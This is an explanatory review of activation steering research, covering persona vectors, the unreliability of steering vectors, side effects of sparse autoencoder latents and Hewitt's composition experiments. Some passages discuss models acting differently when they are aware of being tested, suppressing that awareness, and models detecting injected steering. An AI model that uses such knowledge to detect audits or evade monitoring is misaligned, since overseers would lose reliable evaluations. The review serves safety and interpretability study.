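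Some readers objected to the whole approach. One commenter argued that *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* would discourage the curiosity behind major scientific advances, since Newton and Darwin couldn't have predicted how their theories would be useful. The essay supports curiosity-driven research, but with a time limit and a test at the end. Its writers disagree about how much open-ended research the field needs. The pragmatic advice seems sound for a researcher auditing a model before its release, but it is less obviously right for someone trying to find out what a feature is.

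### Persona vectors

For evaluation awareness, researchers had to think of suitable prompts by hand. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) automates that step for character traits. A user supplies the name of a trait, such as "evil", "sycophancy" or "hallucination", and a short description. The system writes prompts that elicit the trait and prompts that elicit its opposite, then collects the model's responses to both. The persona vector is the difference between the mean activations for the two groups of responses. In tests on Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, adding each vector produced its trait.

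The researchers first used the vectors for monitoring. They wrote system prompts that encouraged or discouraged a trait to varying degrees and measured the activations before the model answered. A high reading on the "evil" vector tended to come before an evil answer, so monitoring could flag a problem before there was an answer for a person or another model to judge. However, the prompts gave explicit instructions, so the test doesn't show how well the vectors would detect gradual drift in an ordinary conversation.

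The second use was to screen training data, and this time the researchers compared the vectors with an alternative. They took samples from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of real conversations with language models, and used a persona vector to estimate how much training on each sample would strengthen a trait. They then finetuned models on samples with high estimates, samples with low estimates, or random samples. Compared with the random samples, those with high estimates strengthened the trait and those with low estimates usually weakened it. This pattern remained after a language model had removed the samples that openly displayed the trait.

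The vectors detected something that a language model reading the text had missed. For instance, requests for romantic or sexual roleplay activated the sycophancy vector, and answers to vague questions encouraged hallucination. These results provide some understanding as well as control, because they suggest how apparently harmless data can change a model's character.

The third use is the most surprising. When training data would give a model a bad trait, the researchers add the vector for that trait during training and remove it afterwards. A simplified calculation shows why this can work. Suppose the original activation is $h_0$ and the model would fit the data best if it moved by 3 units along the trait's vector $v$:

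$$h_{\text{target}} = h_0 + 3v$$

Ordinary finetuning changes the weights until they produce this shift. If the researchers add $3v$ themselves, the unchanged weights already give the target activation, so training doesn't need to change them to produce the shift. When the researchers stop adding $3v$ after training, the activation returns to $h_0$. If they add only $2v$ during training, the weights still have to change to supply the remaining $v$. A real model can also fit the data through other layers and directions, so the cancellation won't be exact.

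In Anthropic's experiments, this preventative steering kept the traits from growing, with little or no loss on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Using the same vector to steer against a trait after ordinary finetuning also worked, but it lowered the model's MMLU score.

Prompting might have a similar effect. Developers could ask the model to show the trait during training and drop the request afterwards, so that the trait comes from the prompt rather than from a change in the weights. Anthropic's announcement doesn't report a comparison of the two methods. Removing the harmful samples would be simpler still, unless the model needed to learn something else from them. Preventative steering is mainly a way to control the model, and it works even if researchers don't know how the model produces the trait.

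Persona vectors are easy to make once researchers have named a trait, whereas OpenAI found its "toxic persona" latent by searching through a dictionary of features. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes later work that made ten persona vectors, one for each end of the Big Five personality dimensions, and found that they could be combined arithmetically. This gives some support to the additive rule behind steering, despite Hewitt's counterexample.

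### Steering in deployed products

There is little public evidence of companies using steering in products. The clearest case is a safeguard that Anthropic announced for Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and withdrew within days. Anthropic wanted to make the model less useful for developing competing frontier models. It said in the original system card, quoted by Willison (2026) in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, that it would limit the model's effectiveness through methods such as prompt modification, steering vectors or a light form of finetuning. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic and would not tell users.

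The announcement listed steering, prompting and finetuning as alternative methods for the same job. It therefore doesn't establish that a steering vector ever altered a customer's answer, and it is only weak evidence that steering offered something the other two methods couldn't. It also gave no measurements of how well steering worked.

Researchers objected strongly to the secrecy. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* argues that the safeguard plausibly conflicted with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave. The constitution commits Claude to helping as well as it can or making clear where it doesn't. A steering vector can break such a commitment without changing the model's weights or adding a visible instruction to its prompt.

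Anthropic replaced the hidden safeguard within 48 hours, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Requests that trigger the restriction now go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user can see when this happens. By 11 June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models included a note that an earlier version had described the original safeguards.

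## Where does steering fail, and what can it not show?

A steering vector can fail to change a model's behaviour as intended, or it can change other things as well. Even when steering controls the behaviour, it can mislead researchers about how the model works, because it can produce the behaviour through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use. Anthropic's tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 used steering both to suppress the model's awareness of being tested and to learn whether its good behaviour depended on that awareness.

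### Vectors that work backwards

Steering studies usually report an average over many prompts, which can hide prompts where the vector has the opposite of the intended effect. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) therefore measured the effect on each prompt separately. They used Panickssery and colleagues' multiple-choice method to make vectors for 40 datasets, most about a single trait or behaviour, and tested the vectors on the chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B.

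For each question, the study subtracted the model's score for the unwanted answer from its score for the wanted one at seven steering coefficients from −1.5 to 1.5, then fitted a straight line to the differences. If the difference is −1, 0 and 1 at coefficients of −1, 0 and 1, the slope is 1. A negative slope means that steering towards the behaviour makes the wanted answer less likely.

For every behaviour, some questions had negative slopes, meaning that steering moved the model in the wrong direction. In several datasets, almost half of the questions did. An average can hide these failures. If steering widens the gap by 3 on two-thirds of the questions and narrows it by 1 on the rest, the average change is 1.67 in the right direction, even though steering has the opposite of its intended effect on one question in three.

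*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) found about that proportion of reversals in Llama 2 7B. Across the 36 datasets, the share ranged from 3% to 50%. Many reversals may be too small to change the model's answer, but they are still a problem for anyone who wants a vector to work on every prompt.

The format of the questions explains some of the variation. Although Tan and colleagues balanced the answer letters in their data, some vectors worked much better when the wanted answer was A, and others when it was B. On yes-or-no questions, steering towards "Yes" was usually easier. These biases accounted for much of the variation in some datasets, but in others most of it remained unexplained. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) describes a more general form of the problem, in which a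 direction calculated from a limited set of examples includes factors that happen to occur alongside the concept.

Researchers can partly predict which steering vectors will be unreliable. Braun and colleagues compared the activation difference for each pair of answers with the average difference, which is the steering vector. Suppose one dataset has the differences (2, 1) and (2, −1), and another has (2, 3) and (2, −3). Both give the vector (2, 0), but the cosine similarity between each difference and the vector is 0.89 in the first dataset and 0.55 in the second. Datasets with higher similarity gave larger steering effects and fewer reversals. Steering also worked better when activations with and without the behaviour overlapped less along the vector. Both checks use only the activations used to build the vector, so researchers can run them before steering.

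Braun and colleagues interpret low agreement as a sign that the model doesn't represent the behaviour as a single coherent direction. Tan and colleagues mention the same possibility, but also suggest that the dataset may be poor or that what people call one behaviour may be several in the model. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* suggests that the vector may instead favour whichever answer is already more probable, which would steer the model away from the wanted answer when that answer is less probable.

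Braun and colleagues tried presenting the examples in seven formats, some with instructions or worked examples, but none solved the problem or was clearly better than the rest. Yet vectors made from the same questions in different formats had cosine similarities as low as 0.07, so nearly perpendicular directions could have similar effects. This makes it hard to call any of them the model's direction for the behaviour.

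A vector also has to work on prompts unlike those it came from. Tan and colleagues added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour to the system prompt or the user's message. Vectors that worked well on the original prompts usually still worked, but less well on average, especially in Qwen. They transferred best when the unsteered model behaved similarly in both settings. This is inconvenient because people often want steering to produce behaviour that the model wouldn't otherwise show.

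### Side effects of steering with latents

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested how precisely researchers can control Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 sparse autoencoder latents related to social bias and political views, taken from the dictionary of 34 million. The researchers varied the steering factor from −20 to 20 and measured accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Between −5 and 5, accuracy stayed close to normal for all 29 latents. Beyond that range it fell sharply, and the model sometimes became unusable.

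Within the usable range, steering some latents had the effect their labels suggested. Raising the steering factor for the "pro-life and anti-abortion stance" latent from −5 to 5 raised the model's choice of anti-abortion answers by 50%. This also raised its choice of anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, although the latent didn't appear to fire on texts about immigration. Steering a latent for immigration changed those answers by only 3.9%.

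Strengthening the latent for "gender bias awareness", which fires on discussions of gender bias, raised the model's gender bias score by 10% and its age bias score by 13%, although one might hope it would make the model less biased. The researchers chose these latents by the texts that activate them, and they concluded that those texts didn't reliably predict what the latents would do to the output.

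Two latents, for neutrality and for multiple perspectives, reduced bias across all nine categories of the benchmark. At a steering factor of 5, the multiple-perspectives latent lowered the age bias score by 17% without reducing benchmark accuracy. But in a small side experiment on abortion and immigration, prompting was about as effective and precise as steering. The researchers steered the model both while it read the question and while it answered, so some side effects may come from changes in how it understood the question.

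Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, point out that normal MMLU accuracy doesn't show that steering works, since a latent with no effect would also leave accuracy unchanged. This is a fair criticism of the accuracy test, but Anthropic's bias tests found large effects for some latents over the same steering range. The criticism does apply to cases like the immigration latent.

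Ronge and colleagues used published dictionaries for all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B to try to reproduce Anthropic's earlier results. They succeeded with a coffee latent at layer 18, which fired on passages about coffee in English, German and Japanese. Strengthening it changed the completion of "My favorite drink is" from a margarita to coffee. But the coefficient needed varied widely between latents, from 2 for coffee to 10 for regret and sadness and 15 for phrases such as "would have". Steering in early layers tended to make the output chaotic, and steering in late layers often did little.

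Another latent, at layer 29, had the label "references to coffee" but also fired on "coffin". The researchers gave the model a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral. Without steering, the model continued with text about a coffin. When they suppressed the latent, it wrote about a casket instead. A latent supposedly about hazards and influential experiences also fired on "exposure" in photography, and suppressing it affected text about cameras.

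In the coffin example, the steering matched the texts on which the latent fired, and only the label was wrong. A better label would solve that problem, but not the one with Anthropic's abortion latent, which affected a topic on which it didn't seem to fire. Ronge and colleagues chose their examples by hand, so the examples show that such failures happen, but not how often.

### Predicting side effects in advance

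Researchers usually discover side effects only after steering. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, tried to predict them beforehand from the properties of 300 latents in each of four models. These properties included how close a latent's decoder direction is to those of other latents, which latents tend to fire with it, and how strongly its direction affects next-token scores.

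Duan wanted latents with a consistent effect across contexts. If $\Delta_i$ is the list of changes that steering makes to the next-token scores in context $i$, and $\bar{\Delta}$ is the average of these lists, one measure of stability is

$$S = \text{average of } \left|\cos(\Delta_i, \bar{\Delta})\right|$$

Duan also counted how many latents in a later layer changed noticeably, and divided this count by the size of the effect on the scores. A latent with a low ratio disturbs less of the model for the same effect.

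A statistical model learned to predict both measures from some of the latents and ranked the others by how cleanly they should steer. Duan then compared the top of the ranking with the bottom on new text. The table gives the results for the main version of the ranking in each model:

| Model | Stability, top | Stability, bottom | Latents disturbed, top | Latents disturbed, bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
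| GPT-2 small | 0.610 | 0.538 | 3.49 | 4.01 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.879 | 0.803 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.174 | 0.214 | 0.433 | 0.450 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.209 | 0.281 |

The ranking significantly improved both stability and the number of disturbed latents in GPT-2, but only stability in Pythia and only the number of disturbed latents in Gemma and Llama. The most useful predictors also differed between models. With a dictionary four times as large for Llama, the benefit was less reliable and appeared in stability instead of the number of disturbed latents. Anyone using this method would have to calibrate it for each model and dictionary.

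The stability measure also can't detect the reversals that Tan and colleagues found, because it ignores the signs of the cosines. Suppose steering changes the scores by 2, 2 and −1 along the same direction in three contexts. The average change is 1, and the cosines with it are 1, 1 and −1, so $S$ is a perfect 1 even though the effect reverses in one context. Duan also reports a version that keeps the signs, which would be 0.33 here. The properties of the latents predicted this version to some extent in all four models. But the table's figures use the version without signs, so they aren't evidence that screening reduces reversals.

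The steering was also weak. Duan added each decoder direction once, at the last token only. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen used coefficients of up to 400 on the chat version of the same Gemma model, where activations at their chosen layer had an average length of 772. Latents that behave cleanly under weak steering may not do so at strengths that visibly change the text. In GPT-2, the top latents disturbed fewer other latents, but this advantage shrank when Duan doubled the coefficient.

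### Damage that ordinary checks miss

Steering can cause side effects even when the target behaviour never appears. *Steering Language Model Refusal* (2024) used a latent to make the small model Phi-3 Mini refuse more requests. The model began to refuse harmless requests too, and its scores for factual recall and reasoning fell. Phi-3 Mini didn't refuse any of the benchmark questions, so refusals can't explain the lower scores. Steering with an unrelated latent caused similar losses, which suggests much of the damage came from steering itself.

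*The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* found that steering can suppress different outputs depending on a model's training. In models that had only learned to continue text, steering against stereotypes reduced stereotyped outputs, as intended. In finetuned models, it mainly reduced outputs unrelated to the stereotypes. An overall bias score can hide this difference.

*A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* recommends testing steered models on small versions of standard benchmarks and measuring how much worse they become at predicting good text. Many steering studies did neither, or used tests that underestimated the damage. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that automatic checks for broken text, which look for repeated loops and unusual lengths, also missed damage in some conditions where word variety had fallen to a third of its normal level.

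Steering can also weaken a model's safety training, so evaluations such as *SteeringControl* (2025) test other behaviours besides the one being steered. Goyal and Daumé argue that steering should preserve closely related behaviour as well as fluency and unrelated abilities, and that the related behaviour should stay intact even on prompts that differ from the ones used to check it.

### Using several vectors at once

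Steering would be more useful if researchers could combine vectors, for example to make a model both more formal and more concise. The simplest method is to add them, but the longer vector can dominate the sum. If one vector has length 10, the other has length 2, and they are at right angles, their sum has a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the longer vector and only 0.20 with the shorter one. *ORBIT* (2026) found that the relative lengths of trait vectors vary from layer to layer, so which trait dominates can depend on the layer where researchers add the sum.

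*On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) tested several ways of applying two steering vectors at once. Every method reduced the expression of the traits by at least 15%, and many outputs were somewhat incoherent. Scaling each vector to length one made the text more coherent, but one trait still tended to dominate. The best compromise was to add both scaled vectors at layer 20, though the two traits were still quite unbalanced.

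Averages of steering vectors may fail simply because they are too weak. jacob g w, a LessWrong user, found more than 800 steering vectors, all perpendicular to one another, that made a language model write code. Averages of these vectors often made the model refuse instead, as single vectors did when scaled down. A comment, *The result of averaging the first 20 generated orthogonal vectors*, suggests weakness as the explanation. The average of 20 perpendicular vectors of equal length is 22% as long as each of them and contains each at one-twentieth of its strength. Adding the vectors would avoid this, but their sum might be too large.

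Some researchers have replaced simple vector addition with other methods. *ORBIT* rotates the activation, which keeps its length the same, and *Beyond Linear Steering* (2025) uses a non-linear method to control several attributes together. Addition can still work, as it did with the persona vectors for the Big Five traits.

### One vector for four tasks

Hewitt showed in November 2026 that scaling and adding vectors can have much stranger effects. In the first of two experiments, Hewitt used gradient descent to find a single vector $v$ and four coefficients such that

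$$\alpha_1 v,\quad \alpha_2 v,\quad \alpha_3 v,\quad \alpha_4 v$$

each steer a model towards a different task. One task was to answer with negative sentiment, for example when describing a weekly visit to the corner shop. At the coefficient for one task, the vector steers towards that task alone. Training rewarded the wanted responses and used a KL penalty, which discourages other changes to the model's predictions.

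The second experiment produced two vectors, $v_1$ and $v_2$, that each steer towards one task but whose sum steers towards an unrelated third.

These results conflict with Olah's two rules for linear representations. Under the first, intensity as scaling, a longer vector should represent more of the same concept. Increasing the coefficient on a vector that makes a model negative should therefore make the model more negative, but in Hewitt's experiment it made the model do something else. Under the second, composition as addition, the sum of two concepts' vectors should represent both, but Hewitt's sum produced neither behaviour.

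Hewitt concludes that models process directions in a highly non-linear way. This may be true, but competition between possible responses could produce similar results without any non-linear processing before the final step. Suppose each vector adds the following amounts to the model's scores for three kinds of response:

| Vector added | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $v_1$ | 40 | 0 | 30 |
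| $v_2$ | 0 | 40 | 30 |
| $v_1 + v_2$ | 40 | 40 | 60 |

When two steering vectors are added, each response's score is the sum of its scores under the separate vectors. But the model turns scores into probabilities, and a lead of 10 makes a response about 22,000 times as likely. The first vector therefore produces task 1, the second produces task 2, and their sum produces task 3. Changing the coefficient can change the highest-scoring task in the same way, as in Taimeskhanov and colleagues' analysis. This explanation works only if a response can't do more than one of the tasks, but a text with negative sentiment can often perform another task too.

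Either way, the experiments cast doubt on labelling a vector by its effect at one strength. In the table's example, a researcher who tested $v_1$ alone would label it "task 1" and miss that it also contains a large push towards task 3.

One objection is that these vectors are unnatural. Hewitt searched a very large space of vectors for ones with exactly these properties, so their existence doesn't tell us how the vectors for ordinary concepts behave. Hewitt replies that vectors found by gradient descent steer better than differences of means, so they aren't a special case, and also questions whether differences of means are any more natural.

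The claim about performance holds only for some training methods. Hewitt cites BiPO and RePS, which train on pairs of responses, but in AxBench the supervised steering vector scored far below the difference of means. As for the main objection, vectors that nobody designed to produce either effect show milder versions of both. The effect of Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's disclaimer latent changed with its strength, and suppressing three of their latents together did damage that suppressing any one alone did not.

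The objection limits what the experiments show about how models represent concepts, but it doesn't help much in practice. Hewitt accepts that some directions may behave linearly and argues only against relying on that linearity. A researcher who wants to use a vector at a new strength or with another vector has to test that case.

### Success by an unused route

Even a vector that works on every prompt may not be one that the model uses. Suppose an activation has three entries and the later layers calculate how formally to write as

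$$\text{formality} = \text{ReLU}(h_2) + h_3$$

On formal text the activation is (1, 0, 1), and on informal text it is (0, 0, 0). The first and third entries both track formality, but no later layer uses the first, so whether the model writes formally depends on the third. The second entry is always zero on ordinary text, although a nonzero value would affect the later layers.

Now take the direction $v = (1, 1, 0)$ and give it the two usual tests:

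1. As a detector, its dot product with the activation is 1 on formal text and 0 on informal text, so it separates them perfectly.
2. As a steering vector, it changes the activation for informal text from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 0). The formality score rises from 0 to 1, exactly its value on formal text.

The direction passes both tests without containing the entry that the model relies on. Its first entry detects formality but has no effect on the output. Its second entry steers the model through a dormant pathway, a route that can affect the output but that the model doesn't normally use. In a real model, nobody could see this by inspecting the entries.

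Another useful test is to remove the direction from the activation for formal text. Projection changes (1, 0, 1) to (0.5, −0.5, 1), and the formality score stays at 1, so the model evidently doesn't need $v$. But this test can mislead too. If the formula had $h_2$ in place of $\text{ReLU}(h_2)$, removing the direction would lower the score to 0.5, because the projection pushes the second entry to an unusual value. Removing a direction that the model does use can also have no effect on the score, if another part of the activation carries the same information.

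The difference of means is safer in this respect. Here it is (1, 0, 1), where the second entry is zero because it is the same in both groups of texts. Hewitt's critics can therefore call a difference of means more natural than an optimised vector in one limited sense: it contains only variation that occurs in the examples, while gradient descent can find any vector that produces the wanted output. At high coefficients, though, a difference of means also takes the model to activations that ordinary text doesn't produce, and the later layers may respond to them in new ways.

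Successful steering with a vector doesn't show that the model itself uses that vector to represent the behaviour. All 800 perpendicular vectors made the model write code, but it would be odd if the model had 800 separate representations of writing code. The vectors may all work through the same direction, because perpendicular vectors can each have a small component along it. For example, (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, but both have a positive component along (1, 0). The 800 vectors could each have a cosine similarity of up to 0.035 with a single direction that makes the model write code. Moving the activation by 30 along any one of them would then move it by up to about 1 along that direction.

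Checking whether a direction predicts behaviour when the model isn't being steered gives better evidence. Anthropic ran this check on the latents for test awareness and found only a weak link to behaviour. Another safeguard is to keep changes within a range the model normally uses, as Engels and colleagues did by moving activations between the positions for actual weekdays.

Researchers can also misread which behaviour steering has changed. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, steered four open models on questionnaires about risk and on tasks that involved taking risks. They applied the same steering in both settings and compared nine ways of making the vectors. What a model reported about its risk-taking and what it did depended on largely separate directions. A vector that makes a model describe itself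 as cautious may therefore barely change its decisions. Similarly, a model steered until it stops mentioning tests may still behave as if it is being tested.

### Can a model notice that researchers are steering it?

Steering is less useful for auditing if the model can detect the injected vector. An auditor might add a vector to make a test seem real to the model, but a model that detected the vector would have a new reason to suspect a test. *Steering Awareness* (2025) showed that researchers can train models to detect activation steering. This establishes that models have access to the information needed to detect steering, but not that they would use it without such training.

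*Steering Might Stop Working Soon* argues that single steering vectors may soon become ineffective on more capable models, which would matter for uses such as suppressing evaluation awareness. It compares weak steering to an intrusive thought, which people may find unpleasant but usually don't act on. Strong steering would be more like a delusion, so it might change behaviour only by damaging the model's thinking.

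The comparison with people is only suggestive. The results on Claude Opus 4.6 are somewhat more relevant, because steering often reduced only the awareness the model expressed. However, a badly chosen vector could produce the same result in a model that didn't notice or resist the steering. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to compare how well the same methods work across models of increasing ability and test whether the models can report the vectors.

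### What researchers must know beforehand

A difference of means is calculated from examples of a chosen concept, and the resulting vector may not be stable if there are only a few. Braun and colleagues got very different vectors from different random samples of 5 to 30 examples, but nearly identical ones, with cosine similarities above 0.99, from samples of 200 to 500. This stability shows only that the vector no longer depends much on which examples are drawn, and it can still include the wrong concept.

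Examples are hardest to collect for some of the failures that safety researchers most want to find. A model might behave well on almost every prompt and do something harmful on a few that nobody has identified, which leaves researchers with no harmful responses to compare with harmless ones. Training a vector on a single example requires less data, but researchers still have to specify the output they want to encourage or suppress.

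Latents don't require labelled examples, and Tan and colleagues mention another way to find steering vectors without labels. With either method, researchers still have to work out what each vector does, at several strengths and on varied prompts, before relying on it.
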